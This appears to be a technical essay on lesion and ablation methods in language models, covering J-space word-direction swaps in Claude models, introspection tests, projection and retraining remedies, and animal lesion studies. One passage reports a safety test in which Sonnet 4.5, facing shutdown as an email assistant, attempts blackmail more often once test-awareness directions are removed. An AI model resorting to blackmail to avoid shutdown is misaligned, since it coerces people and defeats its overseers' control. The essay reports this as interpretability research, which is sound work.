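Here h_ℓ,t is the stream's vector at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts. The matrix W_U turns the final vector into token scores, so each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction at layer ℓ that tends to raise one word's score. Averaging separates readiness to say a word from the effects of one sentence. For example, a state might lead to "eight" in a question about spiders, but it will line up with the direction for "eight" only if it favours that word across many contexts.

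For example, when the model has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" shows up strongly in the lens at intermediate layers, even though it appears in neither the question nor the answer.

The vocabulary has more words than the stream has dimensions, so the directions together may cover the whole stream. But only about 25 are meaningfully active at once, and Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the states that a small number of directions can combine to form. These states account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. The J-space has no separate region whose connections a researcher could cut, because it is a set of patterns in the same numbers that carry everything else. It carries meaningful content in the layers from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

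### Exchanging one word for another

To test whether the model uses these patterns, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged them. Let V contain the directions for two words, and let c be the amounts of each in the current state h. The altered state is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ swaps the two amounts. If the state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 units of "ant" after the swap, and everything else stays the same. The replacement value comes from the current activation, so this is a partial ablation. The strength of the original thought survives under another word's name.

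Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that depend on an unstated intermediate step, swapping that step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The researchers also built a representation of each intermediate step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the representation's variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they held the relevant J-space values at their original levels so that the concept could not re-enter the J-space, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6% of trials. This is good evidence that the patterns matter for more than speech, because the definition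 of the lens did not require the larger part to have so little effect.

Another swap made the model's statements conflict with its behaviour. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the accompanying question.

| Task | Intact | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
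| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Yes | Yes |

The same pattern appeared across eight passages. Of the paper's lesions, this one comes closest to a disconnection. The model's answers about the language would all be correct if the text were French, yet it continues to write competent Spanish. An observer could easily imagine that one part of the model believes the text is French while another knows it is Spanish.

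But the researchers inserted "French" there themselves, and the model's stated answers follow the inserted word, much as a single reporting system shown a cup can report the dog from a donor picture. The swap covered only the question and left the passage's own activations unchanged, so any component that reads the passage directly could still use the original Spanish. The result is strong evidence that naming a language and writing in it use different information inside the model. Continuing a text isn't a report about its language, though, so the experiment involves one reporting system and one skill. The two outputs also come from separate runs with different instructions.

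A related test used passages with lines of a fixed width. When asked how many characters a line had, the model answered 46, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke lines when it continued the text. However, the lens showed almost no numbers in that condition, so there was little to swap. The model evidently keeps its running count in some other form until it is asked for the number.

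### Removing the strongest words

For a broader lesion, the researchers found the ten most active word directions at each token and removed the state's component along them, which is zero ablation of directions. They kept the directions for any words among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the lesion would not simply stop the model from saying its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

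Zero is probably a milder replacement value here than for a whole component, because most words are inactive at most moments and a low value along any one direction is ordinary. But zeroing the ten strongest words together, while keeping the rest of the content, may create a state that never occurs naturally. A passage about spiders, for example, normally activates some spider-related words.

Gurnee and colleagues tested lesioned Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. Even under the heavy lesion, it did about as well as before at multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical, finding the odd one out, and copying answers from a text. Its scores dropped well below those of intact Haiku 4.5 on multi-step questions, analogies, trivia, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. Its scores on school mathematics problems fell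 much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written working contained the intermediate results.

Task difficulty could explain part of this pattern. A general loss of quality would show first in tasks that require the model to produce an answer from scratch, as several of the impaired tasks do. Several of the spared tasks offer a short list of options or contain the answer in the text. The mathematics result is harder to explain this way because the problems are the same in both conditions.

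A narrower lesion affected what the model said about its own situation. In a safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model's reasoning described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model's reports and behavior changed together, which suggests that the lesion removed information both depended on. If it had only disconnected the reporting system, the model should have stopped mentioning the test but continued to behave as if it were in one.

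### Which control ablations they ran

The controls differ considerably between experiments.

| What the researchers tested | Lesion | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions and ordinary text | Ten strongest word directions | Random directions, at medium strength |
| Fourteen tasks | Ten strongest word directions | Intact Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 |
| Descriptions of experience | Ten strongest word directions, early part of the band | Disturbances of equal size along other directions |
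| Avoiding an implied word | One word's direction | Equal disturbance to another word of the same category |
| Passing words between tokens | 1% of attention heads in the band | Random heads from the same layers |

The fourteen-task comparison has the weakest control, because it compares the lesioned model only with undamaged ones. The random-direction control helps show that the lesion's effect on two-step questions was specific, but it used the medium range of layers, so it can't show how much general harm the heavy lesion did.

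The experiment on descriptions of experience had the most demanding controls. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, the intact model used a good deal of sensory and emotional language, while the lesioned model's answers were detached and mechanical. As controls, the researchers disturbed the model by the same amount, at the same layers and tokens, along other directions. They took some of these directions from the model's activations on unrelated text and others from sparse autoencoder features, and they tested further versions that avoided the J-space. The main controls left the amount of experiential language near its usual level, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the lesion's effect.

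These controls have limits. Lesions that covered later layers or removed more than ten directions tended to make the answers incoherent, and Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its descriptions changed. The clear result therefore comes from a chosen range of doses in the larger models. The controls vary the location of the disturbance, but they don't show what would have happened if the researchers had set the ten directions to their average values.

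In the test of avoidance, the model read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and was told to name either the country the sentence implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the band hardly affected how well the model named France, but made it say "France" about five times as often when told to avoid it. Removing the word from the late part made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, which hurt naming and helped avoidance. Disturbing another country by the same amount in the early part affected avoidance much less.

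Lesions at the two depths cause opposite deficits, which is closer to a double dissociation than Phua's result. The deficits are still consistent with a single processing chain in which the early layers register what to avoid and the late layers prepare the word.

### The workspace and the split brain

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, regard the J-space as a landmark finding. On their account, a machine would be conscious if it had both global availability, meaning that selected information can serve many kinds of processing, and self-monitoring, meaning that the machine can gather and use information about itself. They think the J-space meets the first requirement and find preliminary signs of the second, such as the appearance of "damn" in the lens after the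 model fails to suppress a thought.

They also list ways a transformer differs from the brain. It has no loops within a single pass, no dedicated population of units for its workspace, no body, and no lasting memory of what happens to it. In the brain, information enters the workspace in a sudden all-or-nothing burst, which they call ignition, and they think this has not yet been fully demonstrated in Claude. Their commentary isn't entirely independent of the work, since they discussed drafts with the Anthropic team, which added experiments, including the avoidance test, partly in response to their questions.

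Dehaene and Naccache observe that Claude has no hemispheres, and wonder whether a model could be partitioned to host two J-spaces that occasionally disagree, as the hemispheres of a split-brain patient might. None of the published lesion experiments tried this. Removing words from the J-space weakens one shared resource without dividing it into two that could each support reasoning and report.

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, the consciousness researcher Hoel objects to how Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space, which was by working backwards from what a model is disposed to say. If the evidence for consciousness is also what the system says, the prediction and the evidence come from the same source and can never conflict. Hoel calls this strict dependency and argues that it makes a theory unfalsifiable. He adds that the logit lens,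 an older and more direct measure of what a model would say, recovers much of the same structure, as the Anthropic researchers acknowledge.

Hoel also doubts that the workspace is a general feature of language models. In Sonnet 4.5, the geometry of the word directions divides the layers into three distinct blocks, and the middle block is the proposed workspace. Hoel cites another researcher's analysis, which he treats as preliminary, that found no such sharp division in open models. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the transitions between blocks are more gradual in some models, and that the way they sampled layers makes them look sharper than they are.

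Hoel's objection is strongest against conclusions about consciousness and against the simplest lesion results. The lens picks out directions that change what a model says, so swapping them predictably changes its reports. The objection has less force against the results on two-step questions, where the larger part of the representation could have carried the effect but mostly didn't. Hoel anticipates this point and argues that reportable information would naturally be useful for reasoning. That may well be true, but it is an empirical claim about how these models work and doesn't follow from a definition.

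The circularity matters more for a claim about divided reports. A lesion defined by its effect on speech will reliably disturb speech, which shows only that report was lost or altered. The Spanish passages also show an ability continuing without report, but none of the experiments separates one reporter from another.

### Naming an inserted thought

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a lesioned model could also detect a change to itself, using a method adapted from earlier work on introspection in language models. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report anything it detected. In some runs, they added the direction for a word, such as "lightning", to the activations throughout the user's message.

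The model output the inserted word in most trials. The word "lightning" appeared where the reply was supposed to identify the thought, and not earlier, so the insertion had not simply made the model output the word at every opportunity.

The researchers also tested the model with nothing inserted. They started its reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so it had to name one, and the most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question. The answer therefore correctly named a word present in the model's activations but wrongly implied that someone had planted it.

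Naming a thought and detecting a disturbance are different abilities. A test of detection needs both a detection rate (how often the model reports a disturbance when there is one) and a false-alarm rate (how often it reports one when there is none). A model that answers "yes" in 54% of disturbed runs has detected almost nothing if it also answers "yes" in 50% of undisturbed runs, but the same 54% is impressive if it never answers "yes" in undisturbed runs. A correct name is much harder to produce by luck than a correct "yes", but it shows only that the word was available when the model answered.

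This leaves room for a simpler explanation. The direction for "lightning" is, by construction, one that raises the chance of saying "lightning" now or later, so it should have its effect when a reply has just announced a thought and is about to name it. This would also explain the lack of effect at earlier points, where nothing called for a noun. Hoel raises a similar doubt about Anthropic's earlier studies, suggesting that with proper controls the behaviour may not be introspection, though he doesn't develop the point.

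Gurnee and colleagues took a full representation of each concept and split it as before. Inserting the J-space part produced reports nearly as often as inserting the word direction itself. Inserting the remainder, which holds about 93% of the variation, produced few reports even at several times the strength. This second result is the most useful for interpreting lesions because it shows that a model can carry a large disturbance without reporting it. An ablation may therefore do serious damage that the model doesn't report.

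The researchers also removed most of the model's ability to report inserted words. They zeroed the outputs of the 1% of attention heads in the band that most strongly and faithfully copy word directions from one token to another. The rate at which the model reported an inserted word fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Zeroing the same number of random heads in the same layers left the rate unchanged or raised it slightly. In ordinary text, the model's most likely next token changed at 5% of positions after the targeted lesion and 2% after the random ones, so the drop in reporting was not due to a general breakdown.

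The researchers selected the heads partly for how strongly they amplify word directions, so zeroing them probably removed a larger signal than zeroing random heads did. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages instead would show how much of the drop came from losing information about the inserted word. Like the zeroing of Phua's self-model, this lesion stops one kind of information from reaching the report and leaves nothing in the model that could produce a second report.

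Phua's agents offer a weak hint of sensitivity to damage in a much simpler system. They declined to bet on 13.6% of trials with the workspace disabled, compared with 4.4% when it was working. The lesion lowered their confidence more often, but not specifically on the trials they got wrong, as the score of 0.49 shows. In a separate experiment, Phua added noise to the workspace, but the published thresholds cover only how much noise the agents' accuracy could withstand, not whether their confidence fell with it.

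### When a report describes the lesion

The insertion experiments suggest another way to interpret strange reports after an ablation, since resampling a component is very similar to inserting a thought. A model shown a cup while some of its activations come from a picture of a dog might write, "I see a cup, but I keep thinking of a dog." One reporting system could be accurately describing everything it received, even though the report sounds like it came from a divided mind.

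Zero and mean ablation don't insert any particular object, so a model has less to name. It may still produce a word if pressed for one, as "elephant" shows. Asking a lesioned model whether anything feels wrong, or whether another part of it disagrees, encourages this kind of answer. Unless researchers ask the intact model the same question, they can't tell how much of the reply was due to the lesion.

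Removing J-space words made the model's descriptions of itself more detached, but it had the same effect when the model described someone else, such as a person waiting by the phone for news they dreaded. The descriptions kept their detail and became more like a log of events. Stories lost experiential language too, with only a small drop in quality. The lesion evidently changed how the model writes about experience in general, so the detached self-descriptions don't show that the model lost its experience and was reporting the loss.

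Zeroing the heads that copy word directions reproduced about a third of this change, even though it almost eliminated reports of inserted words. The same lesion can therefore affect two kinds of self-report quite differently. A description of one's stream of consciousness can draw on general writing habits, while naming an inserted word depends on a specific signal getting through, so the difference doesn't show that the two kinds of report come from separate reporting mechanisms.

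All of these experiments changed what reached a single reporting system, and in several of them the report fairly described the changed contents. What caused an unexpected answer is therefore more informative than how strange it is. In the cup example, the researcher could replace the dog with a tree and ask again. If the model then reports a stray thought about a tree, it is describing what the researcher put there.

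## Bringing the lesioned network back into distribution

A strange report after an ablation may describe what the researcher inserted, or it may come from an off-distribution state. To rule out the second cause, a researcher can make the state less unusual and see which answers remain. One way is to change the intervention so that the altered state resembles a natural one. The other is to train the network with the lesion in place until the lesioned state becomes ordinary.

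### Projection onto natural states

Projection replaces an altered state with the nearest point in a region that represents natural states. Grant and colleagues describe two ways to define this region. The first is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of natural states. If a component outputs only 9 or 11, the hull runs from 9 to 11, so projection changes a replacement value of 0 to 9. If the component that reads this output subtracts 10, projection lowers the expected squared error from 101 to 2.

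Projection leaves a mean-ablated component unchanged because the hull includes averages. In the earlier example of states on a circle, the hull is the whole disc, including the centre, where no states lie.

The second method, local principal component analysis, follows curves better. It takes the natural states nearest to the altered one, finds the directions in which they mainly vary, and moves the altered state onto the line or plane those directions define. A state halfway between the centre and the right-hand edge of the circle would move roughly to the edge. At the exact centre, all natural states are equally near, so the choice of neighbours is arbitrary. Any choice gives a state that represents a definite direction, so later components receive false information instead of an unfamiliar value.

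Projection can even undo the lesion. Suppose components A and B always output the same point on the circle, and a researcher zero-ablates A and then moves the pair to the nearest natural pair. In that pair, both components output B's point, so A gets back what the ablation removed. With resampling, if B's angle is 0 degrees and the donor's is 90, the nearest natural pair has both at 45, an angle that neither input produced, and B's original angle is lost. A lesion has to break the joint distribution of the two components, so a researcher can safely project each component's states separately, but not the pair together.

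### The counterfactual latent loss

Grant and colleagues' own remedy applies to distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that learns which directions to swap. They add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, that favours swaps with natural-looking results. For each swap, they collect natural states in which every variable has the value it should have afterwards, and average them to get a target. If h is the altered state and t is the target, the penalty is

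½‖h − t‖² − ½ cos(h, t)

The first term grows with the distance between the two vectors, and the second decreases as their directions align. Training changes only the directions used in the swap and leaves the network's weights fixed.

One test of a version of this loss used a small network that sorted points from a two-by-five grid into ten classes, with 16 numbers of random noise attached to each point. Training DAS only to produce the right answers gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 between altered and natural states. Training it only on the new loss reduced the distance to 0.007 and raised accuracy on classes held out of training from 99.7% to 99.9%. The directions found with the new loss also worked better on a differently spaced set of classes. In a language model with seven billion weights, adding a little of the original loss reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy.

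Hidden pathways remain possible, and Grant and colleagues write that a smaller divergence "only reduces the risk surface". The target is also an average, so it may be unnatural, like the centre of the circle. The larger problem for a study of disconnection is that the method needs suitable natural states to exist. In the language model's task, few of the available examples had the required combination of values, so the researchers generated new ones. But if two parts always agree in the intact network, no input produces a state in which they disagree, so the loss has no target for that state.

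Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in the layers after the intervention. In a version of GPT-2 with planted hidden pathways, the penalty reduced the share of DAS's successes that relied mainly on those pathways from nearly all to under 5%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that genuinely carried the answer, the penalty did not remove the false successes. It can therefore steer a search towards a natural route if one is available, but is otherwise a poor safeguard against false successes.

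### Learned models of natural activations

Another approach is to train a second network to recognise natural activations. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise, on a billion activations from the residual streams of language models. To correct an altered activation, they mix it half and half with random noise, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The result keeps much of the altered activation's content but looks more like a natural one.

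Luo and colleagues used this to correct steering, which adds a vector to the activations to push the output towards a topic or manner. Strong steering often makes text incoherent. In one example, the steered model kept repeating a phrase about "the determination of the method", and after correction it produced an ordinary sentence about testing methods. Across several tests, the correction made the text more fluent for the same strength of steering. Some of the repetition that looks like a symptom of a lesion may therefore come from unnatural states, although they did not test ablations.

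Correcting an ablated activation with a diffusion model can restore the information the ablation was meant to remove, a difficulty that steering does not raise. Suppose the model has learned only that a component outputs 9 or 11, and it receives the mean-ablated value of 10. If noise is added to this value, an ideal model would denoise it to 9 or 11 at random, which turns mean ablation into resample ablation. If the model also receives the rest of the residual stream, it may infer the right value from there. Luo and colleagues suggest that giving the diffusion model the original activation could reduce the loss of information. That would help with steering, but in an ablation it would supply the information the researcher meant to remove.

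Their model also handles one token at a time, so it can't be used to check whether the states at two tokens are consistent with each other, and they mostly studied a single layer.

Other recent methods move activations along curves that follow the region of natural activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests this with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Moving an activation in a straight line between two concepts produced unnatural outputs in between, while moving it along a curve fitted to natural activations produced outputs much more like ordinary ones. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for curved paths when changing a model's estimate of a numerical distribution, and *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes how to learn the curve from unlabelled data.

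These methods are suited to changing the network's representation of Monday into one of Thursday. Removing the day altogether would require a natural state that represents no day. If every point on the curve represents some day, no activation on the curve can be that state.

### Training with parts missing

The second family of remedies began with methods for making networks more robust. Dropout, which became common in the 2010s, sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. A network trained this way has processed many scattered zeros, but it has almost certainly never lost a whole attention head. If dropout zeroes each activation with 10% probability, the chance that it zeroes all 64 activations in a head's output at once is 1 in 10⁶⁴.

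Some training methods skip entire layers at random, which is closer to a real lesion. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) ablates a trained model the same way, with the skipped layer passing on its input unchanged instead of adding its own output. If a network was trained with skipped layers, this state is within its training distribution.

Such training also rewards redundancy, such as the backup module in the dropout example from the *Causal scrubbing* appendix. Training a network to tolerate lesions can therefore hide which parts it normally uses.

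### Removing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much difference retraining can make. They studied inputs rather than internal activations, to evaluate methods that rank a picture's pixels by their importance to a classifier. The usual test deleted the top-ranked pixels and measured the drop in accuracy. Their alternative, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces those pixels with an average colour in both the training and test pictures, then trains a new network from scratch.

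When 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, were altered, the original classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the altered pictures reached 63.53%. Retraining therefore eliminated about five-sixths of the drop in accuracy. The altered pictures still contained much of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it in that form.

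Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one whose pixel rankings they set out to test. In their small demonstration with artificial data, only four of the 16 features carried information about the answer. Removing the other twelve quickly harmed the original model, but retrained models lost nothing until informative features were removed too. The formula that generates the data adds shared noise to all 16 features, and the best-fitting model uses the twelve uninformative ones to cancel some of it. The original model therefore did depend on those twelve features. ROAR correctly shows that a retrained model can do without them, but it doesn't show whether the original model used them.

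*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR's scores have a persistent bias related to blurriness. ROAR also removes different pixels from each picture, so the shape of the removed area could reveal what the picture shows. If a method removes exactly the pixels that show a bird, the blank area has the outline of a bird, and a retrained network could learn to recognise it.

### One network for the task and the test

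Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, wanted to avoid testing a separate network. They also rejected part of the usual argument against unfamiliar inputs. They argued that if a researcher replaces some words and a trained model becomes less confident, the replacement certainly caused the change. What the model would have done if trained on such inputs is a question about a different model.

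Their own objection is that a response to an unfamiliar input reflects little of what the model has learned. Suppose a model has learned to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher replaces a word with a marker that means "missing". The marker never appeared in training, so the model's answer depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. A lesioned network's contradictory reports could have the same origin. If copies trained from different starting weights agree when intact but contradict themselves in different ways after the same lesion, those contradictions are unlikely to reflect anything the copies learned from the training data.

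Hase and colleagues address the off-distribution problem by including the removals in training from the start. They gave the model two versions of each training text, one whole and one with 50% to 95% of its words removed, both with the same correct answer. Accuracy on whole texts fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

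The choice of replacement also mattered much less in models trained with the removals. In one comparison of ordinary models, replacing words with vectors of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with the marker. In the models trained with the removals, which were tested on a different dataset, the differences between methods nearly disappeared, though one gap of 2.23 points remained when 80% of the words were missing. This is strong evidence that much of the disagreement between replacement methods came from the models' unfamiliarity with the altered text, at least when the removals are made in the input.

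A researcher could train a network with the connection between two parts cut on some batches and intact on others. The lesioned state would then be in distribution, and the researcher could use the same network for both conditions. But that network would differ from the one ordinary training would have produced.

### A way round the cut

Retraining after a cut may restore the lost communication by another route. In the earlier test with two pictures, each intact reader scored 0.95 on both its own picture and the other part's. Suppose a cut also removes a constant that part B needs, so that B's reader falls to 0.70 on its own picture and 0.50 on A's. If retraining brings the score on B's own picture back to 0.95 but leaves the score on A's at 0.50, B has learned to work without A. If both scores return to 0.95, information about A's picture is reaching B by another path, so the parts are connected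 again.

Training could also create the division the researcher is looking for. If the intact network used one reporting system for both words and selecting objects, rewarding each part for answering alone might build a second. Finding two competent reporting systems after retraining would show that the network can support two, but not that the cut produced them or that they existed before it.

Even without retraining, other components often seem to compensate for an ablated one. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that many of these components were already counteracting the ablated one, and that removing its signal merely leaves their effect unopposed. In each of four language models, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's judgement of whether a statement was true. They then varied the strength of those neurons' signal.

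Any ablation can be treated as a dose of the signal a neuron carries. Suppose a neuron outputs 9 for a true statement and 11 for a matching false one. For each statement, the intact value counts as a dose of 1, the midpoint of 10 as 0, and the matching statement's value as −1. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, which is a dose of 10 for the true statement and −10 for the false one. In both cases, later components receive a signal for "true" ten times as strong as usual, although the researcher meant to remove the signal.

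Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component to the verdict closely followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

Here γ is the strength of a later component's response to the ablated neuron, and "own" is what that component contributes when the dose is zero. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative γ, meaning they opposed the original signal. The components were chosen for their connection with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

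For a disconnection, the useful quantity is the difference between a component's "own" values for true and false statements, because that difference can only come from information that arrives by other routes. A component that stops opposing the lost signal can improve the answer without carrying any of the missing information.

### Sudden silencing and permanent loss in animals

Neuroscientists have found a similar gap between a lesion's immediate effect and its effect after the rest of the system has adjusted. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex with a drug severely disrupted the skill. Yet rats with much larger permanent lesions of the motor cortex still had the skill when tested five to ten days later, with no practice in between.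 One rat that underwent both procedures showed the same contrast.

The researchers then investigated the cause in zebra finches. An area called Nif sends signals to HVC, which is essential for song. When they silenced Nif with a drug, the birds' songs broke down into something like the babble of young birds. But birds whose Nif had been destroyed sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. Recordings from HVC showed that its activity dropped immediately after the damage and its pattern during song changed, and that both recovered over the following days.

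In a computer model, the loss of Nif's input left many HVC neurons below their firing thresholds, so the song slowed or stopped early. Gradually lowering the thresholds restored the song. The birds' songs showed the same slowing and early stops, which supports this explanation, though Otchy and colleagues could not rule out others.

They call an area permissive if a behaviour needs its activity but not its information, and instructive if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour needs. A permissive area is somewhat like the constant part of a component's output, and an instructive one is like the part that varies with the input. Mean ablation keeps the constant part, so it resembles the recovered bird more closely than zero ablation does. A network with fixed weights does not recover on its own, so after a zero ablation it stays in the condition of a finch that has just had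 the injection.

Recovery does not prove that an area was merely permissive, because another area may have taken over its work. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, describes two brain areas that can each trigger eye movements. Permanently losing either one impairs the movements only briefly, but losing both causes a lasting impairment.

Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, devised a test to separate the two explanations. They trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns, then silenced the primary visual cortex on a third of the trials, which greatly impaired performance. When they silenced it throughout every session for six days, the mice largely recovered on the first of those days, but the impairment returned when they went back to silencing it on a third of the trials. If another area had simply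 adjusted to the missing input, the mice should have kept performing well. The researchers conclude that mice normally use the visual cortex for this task and switch to another route when it is unavailable.

To copy this test, a researcher could retrain a network with a connection cut, restore the connection and continue ordinary training, then cut it again. The training before the second cut is essential because, if the weights stayed fixed, the network would then perform exactly as it had before the connection was restored. If the second cut impaired the network again, that would suggest that the network had gone back to using the original connection and that its earlier recovery relied on a different route.

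### What the remedies can establish about a disconnection

Changing the intervention lets us keep studying the original network. If B's reader makes errors about its own picture after a cut, and those errors disappear when B receives a more natural message, the replacement value probably caused them. But if A never sends a message that is both natural and empty, changing the intervention cannot provide one.

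Retraining can show that each part can work alone. If B still fails on its own picture after ample retraining, it probably needs information from A. But we can't use the retrained network to explain the contradictions that the original network produced just after the cut. They may have come from a division that training repaired or a disturbance that training removed.

The songbird model suggests a compromise in which a researcher keeps all the connection weights fixed and adjusts only the constants that B's units add to their inputs, using questions about B's own picture. These constants can replace the steady input that B has lost, but they carry no information about A's current picture. Changing the constants could still activate a previously inactive route from A, so the researcher would have to check that B's reader stays at chance on A's picture.

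## Which ablations can tell disconnection from degradation

An ablation can distinguish disconnection from degradation only if it removes the information passing between two parts of the network, preserves what each part can do alone, and does not introduce misleading information. No replacement value guarantees all three. A convincing test therefore needs several replacement values, along with controls that disturb the network in similar ways without cutting communication between its parts.

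### Verdicts on each method

Suppose part A of a network sends part B information about A's picture. A component ablation also removes that information from A's own reader, while an edge ablation changes only what B receives. The two are equivalent if the sending components serve only B, but the table covers the case where they serve both parts. Its second column covers only the ablated components or edges, since the same information may also travel by another route.

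| Replacement value | Removes the message? | Spares competence as a component ablation? | Spares competence as an edge ablation? | Avoids inserting content? | Use in a disconnection test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Yes | No, A loses its own item | Only if B needs no constant from A | Not reliably, since zero may act as an extreme message | Comparison with the mean |
| Mean | Yes | No, A loses its own item | Usually | Mostly, though A may never send the average | Main cut |
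| Resample | Yes | No, A reports the donor's item | Usually, if the pictures are independent | No, it inserts the donor's item | Finding out whether B's reader works |
| Message from a trial with no picture in A | Yes | No, A loses its own item | Usually | Yes, if such trials are ordinary for the network | Main cut, where available |
| Gaussian noise | No, it only blurs it | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | No | None |
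| Counterfactual | Not reliably | Only if the edit keeps the item | Usually | No, it inserts the edited content | Sham lesion, if the edit keeps the item |
| Optimal | Yes | No, A loses its own item | Usually, but it may open a backup route | As far as any constant can | Second main cut |

When a researcher ablates components, every method that removes the message also makes A lose its own item. A component ablation can show that both readers depend on one source, but it can't separate the two readers.

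When ablating an edge in a network whose stream is never empty, mean ablation is the best default because it keeps the constant part of A's message without indicating any particular object.

### Preparing the network

A network like the earlier two-part example might have a reader for stream A that answers in words and a reader for stream B that picks an object from a row. Each stream again has its own picture of a cup or a ball, and the streams exchange messages, so each reader can answer questions about both pictures.

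The researcher first measures each reader's accuracy in the intact network, both on its own item and on the other's. All four accuracies have to be high, because a lesion can't remove an ability the network never had. Both readers choose between the same two objects, so that naming is no harder than selecting. Each question comes after the pictures, so its wording can't affect how the network processes them.

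The questions are all about the pictures, because asking a lesioned network whether it feels disconnected would add little. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered activations in eight language models with up to 15 billion weights and asked the models whether anything had changed in their computation. None did better than chance. Yet in the two models he studied most closely, a simple classifier could detect the changes from the activations, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75%.

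The researcher then divides the trials into three sets, using the first to locate the edges and calculate the replacement values, the second to train decoders, and the third only for the final test. A network built with two streams has a clear border between its parts, but an ordinary transformer does not, so the researcher would have to assign its components to A or B using the first set. Someone who drew the border after seeing the test results could choose one that made the parts look separate.

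### Cutting every route

To find the routes from A to B, the researcher changes A's picture and keeps B's the same. Any activation in B that changes must have received something from A. The researcher traces these changes back to the edges between A and B, repeats the process from B to A, and cuts all the edges found at once. Weakening them gradually is harder to interpret, because a signal at a tenth of its usual strength may still be fully readable.

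The researcher then cuts the same edges in separate runs, replacing the messages with zeros, means, optimal constants or resampled messages. When resampling, the researcher takes all of A's messages from one donor trial so that they are consistent with each other. If messages pass back and forth, A's messages may also contain information about B's picture. The donor run should have the return route from B to A cut, or B may receive false information about its own picture.

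When the replacement values are constant, researchers can check whether the cut is complete by running the cut network twice, with different pictures in A and the same picture in B. If the cut is complete, every activation in B will be the same in both runs, apart from rounding. If any differ by more than that, A still influences B, and the researchers then need to test whether that influence identifies A's picture.

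### Decoding what still crosses

A decoder is a small classifier that tries to identify A's picture from B's activations. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* reports a similar check on agents whose cue information could travel only through a shared workspace. Phua trained a decoder to identify the cue from the agents' internal states at moments when they could not report, then subtracted the score of the same decoder trained on shuffled labels. When the workspace was working, at any capacity, the decoder beat this baseline by about 0.51, which is close to perfect. When the workspace was disabled, the decoder scored 0.12 below the baseline, so it detected no trace of the cue elsewhere in the agent.

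*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses decoders to grade interventions on completeness and selectivity. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention changes the property it targets, and selectivity is how well it leaves other properties unchanged. In the two-stream network, A's picture is the property to remove from B, and B's own picture is the property to preserve.

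If an intervention is meant to remove a property with k possible values, its completeness is

1 − (k / (k − 1)) × δ

where δ is the total variation distance between the decoder's probabilities and an even split. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the decoder gives "cup" 70% and "ball" 30% after the cut, δ is 0.2 and completeness is 0.6.

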